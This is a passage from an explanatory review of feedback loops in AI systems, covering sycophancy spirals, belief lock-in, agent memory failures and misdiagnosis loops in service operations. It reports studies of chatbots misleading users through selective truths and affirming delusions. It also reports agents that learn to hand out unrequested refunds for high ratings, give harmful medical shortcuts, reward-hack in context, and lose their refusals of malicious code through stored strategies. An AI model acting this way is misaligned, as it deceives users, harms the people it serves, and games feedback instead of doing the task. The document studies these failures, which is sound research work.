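Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not stop the spirals. In the simulation, it has two facts to choose from each round. Only 40% of facts favour the false view, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two does. The chatbot can then mislead the user by mentioning that one, without saying anything false.

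Spirals were also far less common when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but declined above 50% because the flattery became obvious. For a warned user, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

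The simulation shows that a belief loop doesn't require a gullible user. It doesn't estimate how often such loops happen to real people. The simulated user gets all her evidence from the chatbot, with no friends, books or other sources to consult.

Belief loops can also run through training and affect a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a false one becomes very hard to correct. In the paper's mathematical model, users estimate an unknown number from their own noisy observations. They report their estimates and confidence to an AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. Each user counts their own opinion twice, because they treat the result as independent evidence when it already includes that opinion.

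Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0.1 means counting the other's stated confidence at a tenth of its value. One trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

n · λ₁ · λ₂

which is the gain. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the gain is exactly 1. With trust of 0.12 it is 1.44, so the recycled confidence grows by 44% per trip, while new observations arrive at a constant rate and matter less and less. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the gain is above 1, the users' estimates will almost certainly never converge to the true value. At or below 1, they do.

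Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust a source less when it pools a large crowd, so the threshold may be harder to cross than it looks when n is in the millions. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error. A group whose early observations were good could lock in a value very close to the truth.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each held an opinion on a question from an online debating forum, and another copy of the model played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported back. On all four questions, opinions that started far apart converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen if people behaved this way.

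### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a website offering free access to OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of concepts in users' own messages, mainly those concerning morality, politics or religion. If models were feeding people's ideas back to them, this variety should shrink, and shrink faster after each switch to a model trained on more recent human data.

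The results were mixed. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three version switches that Qiu and colleagues could study, although one of these results depended on the measure. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. New versions differ in many ways besides the age of their training data, and users may bring different tasks to them. Users can also draw on a narrower range of concepts without holding false beliefs.

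Spirals in individual conversations are easier to observe, but the known cases are not a representative sample. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many of them recruited through a support group. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. In 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. About one in three of the chatbots' replies to users who admitted to thoughts of violence were encouraging.

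Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. A belief loop would produce this pattern, but Moore and colleagues note that such messages could be a result of long conversations as well as a cause. The researchers also left out logs that showed no delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary conversations, so we can't tell how unusual 80% is. Their study is good evidence that chatbots often affirm people during a spiral, but it can't show how often spirals occur or how many of these people would have developed delusions anyway.

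Two other findings support parts of the mechanism. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. The answers also made them trust and prefer the AI more, so the people affected by the flattery were also likely to reward it. OpenAI found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so. This effect would let a belief loop continue from one conversation to the next.

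### When feedback from people reduces errors

Ratings also contain information that developers can't easily get elsewhere. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and NVIDIA's team found its misrouted questions by starting from thumbs-down ratings. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the GPT-4o problem within two days of launch. At Meta, the reward model's scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions later received. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, and people who gave more thumbs-down were less likely. Ratings therefore measure users' satisfaction at least partly, though a satisfied user may still have a wrong answer.

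Optimising for people's preferences often makes a model more truthful. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models gave higher scores to answers that corrected the user. On those prompts, selecting the highest-scoring answer from more candidates made sycophancy less common.

Working with a good model can improve people's judgement too. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, and in a follow-up with more practice it fell by 3.6 points. They gave these estimates before seeing the algorithm's. If such people reviewed the algorithm's work, the loop would make both more accurate. But a biased algorithm shifted people's estimates just as strongly in the wrong direction, and they underestimated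 how much it had influenced them.

Whether a feedback loop corrects errors or spreads them depends first on whether people can see the errors. A customer who asks about vacation days and gets a list of public holidays will notice the mistake, and a bad rating then helps correct the model. The user of Williams and colleagues' booking assistant could not see that the tool had failed, and so rated a confident lie higher than an honest apology. People who rate an answer before its consequences appear can miss errors in the same way. This is one reason OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

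The effect of feedback also depends on how independent people's judgement is. Airbnb's reviewers improved its support assistant partly by recording what knowledge was missing from its answers, which brought in facts the model didn't have. A reviewer who only approves or rejects the model's suggestions adds less, and one who has come to share its biases may add nothing. Asking reviewers to answer before seeing the model's suggestion is not enough to keep their judgement independent, since people in the face and dot experiments did this and still absorbed the bias over time.

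Biased ratings can still be useful if another part of the training counteracts the bias. With a small weight on hearts, Meta's chatbot gained approval, became only modestly less helpful, and did not say goodbye over and over, although "bye" still became nearly three times as common. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. For each prompt with a false belief where m₁ is larger than m₀, developers would subtract log(m₁/m₀)/β from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the earlier example, this would hold agreement at 20% instead of letting it rise to 27%. But developers need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and strong training may produce forms of agreement that the detector misses.

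Whether a belief loop amplifies or corrects errors depends on how much evidence reaches the user from outside the conversation. In Chandra and colleagues' study, the simulated user almost always avoided a false belief when the chatbot chose its facts impartially, even though she started with no knowledge and each fact was weak evidence. A friend who disagrees can provide a similar correction for a real user, as long as they still talk.

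## When an agent learns from its own notes and playbooks

Many agents keep notes on past tasks and read some of them before starting a new one. These notes change the model's input, so an agent's behaviour can change without retraining, and a mistake in one task can affect the very next one.

Pan, Jones and colleagues described loops of this kind in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one example, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter retrieves its earlier posts and writes more controversial versions, which attract more engagement but are also more toxic. Pan and colleagues pointed out that tests on fixed datasets miss this problem because nothing the agent does in such a test changes its later input.

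### The memory loop

An agent's memory usually holds runs and lessons. Runs are records of what the agent did and how it turned out. Lessons are rules, plans or summaries that the agent has drawn from its runs and may collect in a playbook. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes the feedback loop in four steps. For task number k, τₖ is the task, Mₖ is the stored runs and Sₖ is the stored lessons.

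1. The agent retrieves relevant material up to some limit B: Cₖ = R(τₖ, Mₖ ∪ Sₖ, B).
2. The model π carries out the task with that material in its input, which produces a run: eₖ ~ π(· | τₖ, Cₖ). Here e stands for a run, not for an error as in the earlier equations.
3. The agent stores the run with its outcome yₖ: Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ ∪ {(τₖ, eₖ, yₖ)}.
4. The agent distils new lessons Aₖ from its runs, then adds them to the old ones, merges them or prunes some: Sₖ₊₁ = Uₖ(Sₖ, Aₖ; Mₖ₊₁).

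The agent starts its next task with the new runs and lessons in its memory. Suppose the shop with the 14-day error replaces its support assistant with such an agent. The loop could then fail in four ways.

| Failure | What happens | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | The agent retrieves a stored error and copies it | It finds an old chat with the 14-day answer and gives that answer again |
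| Reproduction | The agent relearns a deleted lesson from runs that the lesson shaped | Staff delete the 14-day rule, but the agent infers it again from chats in which it turned customers away |
| Context collapse | The agent rewrites its notes and loses the detail | Forty rules about returns shrink to "follow the returns policy" |
| Shortcut learning | The agent repeats whatever accompanied success in the past, even where it does harm | Customers who received refunds left high ratings, so it offers refunds to people who only had a question |

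Propagation and reproduction carry an error forward, while context collapse loses correct information. A shortcut can form even if every stored record is accurate.

### Copying stored errors

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured propagation in three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It started with 100 stored examples, worked through 2,392 questions and retrieved four similar examples for each. The second plans short routes for a self-driving car, and the third identifies attacks on a computer network. The researchers varied only which new runs each agent stored.

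| New runs that the agent stored | EHRAgent, accuracy | Driving agent, success rate | Network agent, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. As the memory fills up, close matches become more common and the agent copies stored answers more closely, whether they are right or wrong.

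EHRAgent scored 3.9 percentage points lower when it stored everything than when it stored nothing, and 22 points higher when it stored only what passed the strict check. Most of the gap between 13.0% and 38.9% is therefore improvement that the bad records prevented. The strict check simulated a human reviewer by comparing each run with the correct answer, so it brought in reliable outside information that a company may lack.

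The quality of the records mattered far more than their number. The driving agent ended up with about as many records when a language model chose them (1,161) as it did under the strict check (1,178), but its success rate was 37.0% with the first set and 50.9% with the second.

To isolate the effect of stored errors, Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of the driving test. They retrieved the same examples for each task but replaced the agent's stored routes with correct ones, so any difference in performance had to come from mistakes in the records. At first, all the agents that stored new runs did worse than their error-free versions. The gap widened for the agents that stored everything or relied on a language model's judgement. It closed for the agent that used the strict check, and after roughly 2,000 tasks that agent did slightly better than with correct routes, perhaps because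 it could reuse its own successful routes more easily.

This is good evidence of propagation, but a widening gap doesn't show that the gain is above 1. The driving agent began with 180 routes from the training data, and its own routes made up a growing share of the memory, so the gap would have widened for a while even with a small gain.

The gain depends partly on how many records an agent reads. Suppose an agent retrieves four records per task, and each wrong record has a 30% chance of causing a wrong answer. While errors are rare, the gain is about 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 if the agent stores every run, and about 0.12 if a filter stops 90% of the wrong runs. If an agent retrieves one record per task, as the driving agent did, copying alone can't raise the gain above 1, but it can exceed 1 if each copy also makes the error larger.

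Deleting records can help too, if the agent can tell which ones are bad. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had given poor results on average over several uses. When they used the strict check to judge results, this raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. Also deleting rarely used records brought accuracy to 42.9% and left 248 records instead of 1,012. But when they used a language model to judge results, the same kind of deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because a poor judge admits bad records and then deletes good ones.

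### Deleted lessons that come back

People can read an agent's lessons, so removing a false one looks much easier than removing a false belief from a model's parameters. Wang and colleagues explain why deletion may not be enough. They write the path of an error as

s_parent → eⱼ → H → s_candidate

where an old lesson shapes a run, the run becomes one of the records H from which the agent distils its next lessons, and a new lesson repeats the error. If staff delete only the old lesson, the run stays in memory, and so do any lessons that the agent has already derived from it.

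For a new lesson to continue this chain, the records behind it must include a run for which the agent had a bad lesson in its input (with chance q), the new lesson must then be bad (α), and the agent must then store it (η). If these chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance of all three is q·α·η, or 10%. Developers can break the chain by leaving the affected runs out of the records, which makes q zero, or by rejecting every bad lesson, which makes η zero. The product leaves out how many new lessons a single bad one influences, so it is not the loop's gain.

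The evidence that this happens in practice is weak. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues traced lessons back to their "parents", the older lessons in the agent's input during the relevant runs. They flagged a lesson as bad if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on test tasks where it retrieved that lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 points.

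That pattern could arise without any inherited error. Suppose a correct lesson concerns an unusually hard kind of task. The agent retrieves the lesson mostly on hard tasks, which it often fails, so the lesson gets flagged. New lessons from those runs also concern hard tasks and get flagged for the same reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also lack group sizes and margins of error. They call the result an association consistent with reproduction, not proof of it. A direct test would plant a false lesson in one copy of an agent, delete it after some tasks, and compare how often it then appeared in that copy and in one that never had it.

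### Whether to keep lessons at all

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent store its past runs but not the lessons it draws from them. For each task, their agent retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly or first writes temporary guidance from them, which can be a pattern from successful runs, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these options based on what has worked on similar tasks, and it deletes any guidance afterwards. For example, before heating an egg in a simulated kitchen, the agent might look at failed attempts to heat a tomato and write a reminder to pick the food up first.

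The researchers used three open models to compare this design with permanent memories in three text-based environments covering household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on new tasks. The table gives the average success rate after the tenth round across the nine combinations of model and environment.

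| What the agent kept | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Runs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Runs | 53.5% |
| Runs, with temporary lessons for each task | 59.9% |

Every type of memory was better on average than none, despite the paper's title. But in seven of the nine combinations, an agent that kept both lessons and runs did worse than one that kept only runs. With Llama-4-Scout, keeping both lowered success on the science tasks to 7.2%, below the 9.4% the model achieved with no memory.

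A narrower comparison varied only whether the agent discarded or stored its guidance after use. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. The advantage of discarding was 12.3 points for the same model on shopping tasks, and 3.3 and 6.7 points for a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. This is good evidence that stored lessons harmed these agents, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. The agents may have copied false lessons, relearned them, or applied sound lessons to the wrong tasks. Discarding the guidance also leaves part of the feedback loop in place, because the agent keeps the runs that the guidance shaped.

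In some cases, agents that kept lessons did as well as or better than agents that discarded them. With the model Gemma-4-31B, the agent that kept both runs and lessons scored 56.3% on the science tasks, against 54.1% for the one that discarded the lessons. On household tasks, an older method that stores written reflections scored 98.0% against 97.3%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Filtering the lessons had a larger effect. When GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before the agent stored it, the success rate with a lessons-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0% on shopping tasks. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to the agent that normally discards them, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. These two results have no margins of error.

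Lessons may be worth keeping if an agent forms them more carefully. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, found that an agent that only accumulated lessons improved at first, then got worse, and eventually did worse than an agent with no memory. They attribute this partly to tasks that succeed despite faulty reasoning, from which the agent may store a false lesson. Their system attempts each task several times and compares the attempts to find which decisions mattered. It then checks the resulting lesson against existing ones, merges duplicates, and records when each lesson applies.

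With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, revised lessons raised the share of real software problems that the agent solved from 81.5% to 88.5%. On web tasks the success rate rose from 64.2% to 72.9%, while two other memory systems left it almost unchanged. Strong models can therefore benefit from revised lessons too, although the method requires several attempts per task.

### Playbooks that lose their detail

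Merging and revising lessons is also risky. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its entire playbook after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps, the playbook had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the agent compressed the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without a playbook.

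Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It resembles model collapse, but it needs no training and can happen in a single step. Each rewrite starts from the previous version, so the agent can recover a lost rule only by learning it again.

The proposed fix is to stop the model from rewriting the whole text. The playbook becomes a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or did harm. The same language model attempts a task, draws lessons from the attempt, and then proposes small additions or changes to the list. An ordinary program merges these edits, so the model can't drop unrelated items by summarising the playbook. A separate step removes near-duplicates.

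On AppWorld's standard test tasks, an agent with no playbook averaged 53.3% across two measures of success. The new system averaged 56.9% when it rewrote the whole playbook and 70.3% when it made itemised edits. Full rewriting was still slightly better than no playbook, which suggests that a collapse as severe as the one after step 60 isn't inevitable, but most of the improvement came from the itemised edits.

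Itemised edits preserve false lessons as well as true ones, so they work best where the agent gets reliable feedback. In AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code runs, its score rose from 42.4% to 59.5% across the easier and harder tasks without being given the correct answers. Results on financial work were less consistent. When the agent labelled terms in company reports without learning the correct labels, its playbook lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. With the correct labels, accuracy rose to 76.7%. But on financial calculations, the agent improved from 67.5% to 78.5% without the answers.

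Accuracy also held up surprisingly well when some of the lessons in the playbook were bad. Zhang and colleagues deliberately added harmful lessons while the agent learned the financial labels. Without them, the playbook raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%. With a harmful update at every fifth step, accuracy still reached 76.1%. It fell below the starting point, to 66.7%, only when every update was harmful. But the agent had the correct labels in this test, so the good updates between the bad ones could counteract them. An agent that judges its own success would have less protection.

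Zhang and colleagues recommend long, detailed playbooks, while Wang and colleagues recommend storing no lessons, but both avoid repeatedly compressing the agent's experience into a summary. They differ mainly on whether an agent can recognise its bad lessons. Keeping lessons seems worthwhile when the agent can check its work against correct answers or a running program. Without such a check, the case for keeping only records of its runs is stronger.

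### Shortcuts that worked before

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for unintended and harmful changes in an agent that improves itself. In one example, a customer service agent stores its past cases along with customers' ratings. Refunds tend to go with high ratings, so the agent starts to offer refunds to customers who haven't asked for one. Its records may be accurate, but it treats a high rating as the goal, when the company wanted to solve customers' problems at a reasonable cost.

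In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, this change happened suddenly. An agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds and received ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its rate of unsafe answers was stable until round 60, then rose sharply. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. Of their memory experiments, this is the closest to a complete loop, because the agent's own action produced the record that changed its later actions. The simulation covered only one scenario, the public was simulated, and ten test requests give only a rough rate.

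For their larger test of shortcuts, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, rather than letting the agent build its own memory. Each case had a list of past actions with the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the records favoured calming the patient down, and the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the stored records. The test shows how models respond to a misleading history, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would accumulate one.

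In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 40 cases of the same design on 11 newer models. In customer service, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% without the memory to 100% with it, and nine other models reached 90% or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas, so this kind of history does not make every model give unsafe answers. The sales cases are harder to interpret because every model except Claude gave unsafe answers to 40% to 80% of them even without the memory, so the stored records caused only part of the final rate.

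Memory can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the stored material has nothing to do with safety. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software bugs for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write malicious programs. It refused 99.4% of the requests without these strategies in its input and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the memory came from the agent's own work, this result is stronger evidence than the handwritten cases. But the comparison covers only one point before learning and one after, so we can't tell from it whether further rounds would have made the problem worse.

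Shao and colleagues reversed part of the damage by telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide independently. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of harmful shortcuts in the handwritten cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Liu and colleagues also found that such reminders had only a limited effect on newer models.

Agents can store programs as well as advice. In another of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, because the stored tool had a flaw or because the agent used it without a necessary check. Liu and colleagues found rates of 24% to 56% in newer models. A stored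 tool can repeat an error more reliably than a written lesson, since it runs the same way each time.

An agent's workflow can change too. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to find the workflow that scored best on ordinary programming tasks. That workflow generated three solutions and combined them into one, favoring detail. When the request was for malicious code, the most detailed solution was often the most harmful, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

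Liu and colleagues also monitored agents that modified their own configuration while taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They report that interacting there may not make the agents less safe.

### Agents that ignore their lessons

A stored lesson can do harm or good only if it changes what the agent does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by tampering with the memories of four agent systems. They shuffled the steps in past runs or replaced the runs with ones from unrelated tasks. They also corrupted lessons, swapped them for irrelevant advice, or replaced them with meaningless symbols. If an agent relies on its memory, this tampering should change its performance.

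Damaging the runs usually lowered performance substantially, but damaging the lessons often made almost no difference. One of the systems, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Removing them lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or symbols had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. The agent seemed to benefit from having text in that part of its input, regardless of its content. Larger models performed better overall, but their lessons influenced them just as little.

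Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons. Many lessons are too vague to guide a decision. Models also give more weight to the current task than to retrieved advice. And on some tasks, such as answering factual questions, the model already has enough knowledge that neither runs nor lessons matter much.

This weakens the memory loop's effect, whether the records are right or wrong. In the example with four records per task, each wrong record had a 30% chance of causing an error, so the gain was 1.2. If the records are lessons and that chance is only 5%, the gain falls to 0.2, and correct lessons will do similarly little good.

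Lessons that agents mostly ignore can still cause failures. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks in which an agent succeeded without its lessons and failed with them. With the model Qwen3-32B, 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website, happened because the agent got distracted and pursued a goal that the lesson suggested instead of the user's goal. In other cases, agents relied on an outdated description of a page, or stopped early because a lesson made them expect a certain result.

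If meaningless symbols can work as well as real advice, then in the studies where stored lessons did great damage, some of the harm might also come from the extra text rather than its content. One could test this in the refusal experiment by giving the coding agent an equal amount of irrelevant text and seeing whether its refusals fell as far.

Content does matter in some cases, though. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of concrete procedures for 30 AppWorld tasks, one correct and one incorrect. The agent succeeded on 23% of the tasks with no procedures, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The 3-point drop from no procedures to incorrect ones is only about one task, but the 20-point gap between correct and incorrect procedures suggests that the agent was following them. Specific advice may be harder to ignore. That could also explain why Wang and colleagues'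 temporary lessons, which the agent wrote for the task at hand, worked well.

Past runs influence an agent more than its lessons do, so developers correcting a mistake should check both. An agent that ignores many of its lessons may still copy its old runs closely. If the shop's staff deleted the 14-day rule but kept the chats in which the agent had applied it, the agent could go on copying those chats. Developers may overlook past runs because lessons are shorter and easier to read.

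## When a diagnosis changes the system it describes

Engineering teams also write down what they think caused an outage, and the engineers or AI agents who later face a similar one read that account. If the account is wrong, they may repeat its mistake, as agents do when they copy their old runs.

A diagnosis can also change the system more directly, when a team applies a fix for the cause an engineer has named. The team then uses the changed system's behaviour to judge that diagnosis and make the next one. Similarly, a sepsis alert can prompt a treatment that changes the outcome it predicted. Wrong diagnoses can go uncorrected because systems sometimes recover for reasons unrelated to the fix.

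### Symptom, cause and trigger

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of AI in running online services. In one example, a payment service's new release keeps data in a cache (a temporary store) that has no size limit. As the cache fills the memory, the program pauses more often to free space, so payments slow down. The checkout system resends the slow requests, and the extra traffic slows the service further until an alarm goes off.

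The alarm is a symptom, the abandoned orders are the impact, and the unlimited cache is the cause. The survey defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. A trigger is the event that turns a dormant fault into an incident, such as a busy evening that fills the last of the memory. An engineer who notices only the extra traffic that evening might conclude that the service has too many customers.

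Restarting the service empties the cache, so payments speed up for a while, but the fault remains. Going back to the previous release removes the fault.

Suppose the cache takes a week to fill. An engineer blames heavy traffic for slow payments, restarts the service, sees payments speed up and closes the incident. A week later, a colleague finds that record, does the same and gets the same result. After ten weeks, the team has ten records of a restart fixing a traffic problem, and each one has made the wrong diagnosis look better supported. Each restart also clears the memory, which held the best evidence of the real cause.

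### How a wrong diagnosis becomes a confirmed one

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) divides automated repair into eight stages. The wrong diagnosis of the payment service could pass through all of them as follows.

| Stage | What people or software do | In the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Raise a signal | An alarm reports slow payments |
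| Triage | Remove duplicate alarms, classify the incident and set its priority | The incident resembles last month's traffic surge, so it gets the same label |
| Diagnose | Identify the cause | An agent finds extra traffic and blames customers, although much of it is repeated requests |
| Plan | Choose a fix | The agent proposes a restart |
| Approve | Apply a policy on whether a person must confirm | A restart is routine, so nobody examines the reason for it |
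| Remediate | Carry out the fix | The restart empties the cache |
| Verify | Check that the system has recovered | Payments are fast again |
| Learn | Record the incident for future use | The agent stores "traffic surge, fixed by restart" |

A mistaken diagnosis becomes "confirmed" at the verification stage because that stage tests only whether the system recovered. Recovery is weak evidence for a cause if the system would have recovered anyway, or if the same fix relieves several different problems.

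Suppose a team handles 100 incidents. It diagnoses 70 correctly, and all of these clear after the fix. Of the 30 it gets wrong, 15 clear by themselves, perhaps because a burst of traffic ends or a supplier repairs its own service. The other 15 continue, so the team keeps investigating them. It now has 85 records in which recovery followed the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is wrong in 15 of them, about 18%. A manager who counted recoveries would think the team was right 85% of the time, when it was right 70% of the time.

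Verification caught half of the errors, but the share it catches depends on how often wrongly diagnosed incidents clear by themselves. If 10% did, 3 of 73 records would be wrong (4%), compared with 24 of 94 (26%) if 80% did. Verification is therefore weakest for faults that come and go.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues warn that a system may later retrieve an incorrect diagnosis as support for another. They recommend storing the verified outcome and an expiry date with each record, since a procedure that worked once can become unsafe after the system changes. None of the memory systems in the survey is reported to do this reliably.

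### Failures that outlast their trigger

A service's own attempts to recover can also keep a failure going. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for such cases. In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop in the code keeps it there after the trigger is gone.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A brief surge creates a queue, and requests wait so long that the programs that sent them time out and send them again. Once nearly every request is sent twice, the service receives about 1,400 a second. The queue therefore keeps growing after the surge ends, and the service spends much of its time answering requests that no program is still waiting for.

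If a share p of the requests times out and each of these goes out once more, the load is

700 · (1 + p)

which exceeds 1,000 when p is above 43%. Below that, the queue shrinks and the service recovers by itself. Above it, the overload sustains itself, so a slightly longer surge can turn a short delay into a long outage. To end it by reducing demand, the team must cut the original requests to below 500 a second, because the service could then handle them even if they all arrived twice. Charapko (2024) gives a very similar example, with a normal load of 750. The normal load is safe before the surge but too high after it.

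The failure is hard to diagnose because the surge that triggered it may be over by the time engineers investigate. Seeing a normal number of customers, they may blame a shortage of servers. Even if they find and remove the trigger, the service doesn't recover, so their correct finding looks wrong.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that even "overload" describes only a symptom. They trace these failures to parts that each help to stabilise the system on their own but destabilise one another. For example, resending a request that may have been lost is sensible, as is having a server work through its queue. In their simulation, a server handles 35 requests per step, while clients send 30 and resend any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovers after a short surge, but after a longer one the backlog grows without limit.

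The usual emergency response is to turn some customers away. In the simulated system, waiting longer before each retry eliminates the failure. Serving original requests before retries can also eliminate it, without the extra waiting. An engineer who blamed the failure on a lack of capacity probably wouldn't try either of these fixes.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and linked them to at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Presenting the study, Huang (2022) reported that the outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours and that incorrect handling led to future incidents. But metastable failures are rare. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, point out that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of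 cloud failures. A team that removed all retries after one retry storm would probably have more outages.

### Two loops in one AWS outage

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage involving ordinary automation and doesn't mention AI. Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of a program that manages network addresses interfered with each other and left DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend, with no addresses in one region. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to step in, and they had restored the addresses by 2:25 the next morning.

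By then, another program had lost its leases on many of AWS's physical servers, and it can't start new customer machines on a server without a lease. It began renewing the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The failure continued after its trigger was gone, and the engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several other remedies, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected machines to clear the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the original repair.

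A restart was the right fix here because the queue itself was sustaining the failure. In the payment service, a restart helped just as quickly but left the cause in place. Someone who reads only "restart worked" in the record can't tell these two cases apart.

The second loop began when a program misdiagnosed healthy machines as failing. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across many machines, and automatic health checks remove those that seem to be failing. That morning, new machines came into service before their network settings had reached them, so some healthy machines failed their checks. The software removed them, put them back when the next check succeeded, then removed them again. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which delayed the checks and triggered automatic failovers that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36,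 which brought the healthy capacity back.

In this loop, acting on one wrong diagnosis made later diagnoses less reliable. In response, AWS limited how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover. This caps the damage from a wrong health check but won't make the checks more accurate.

### How well AI systems diagnose incidents

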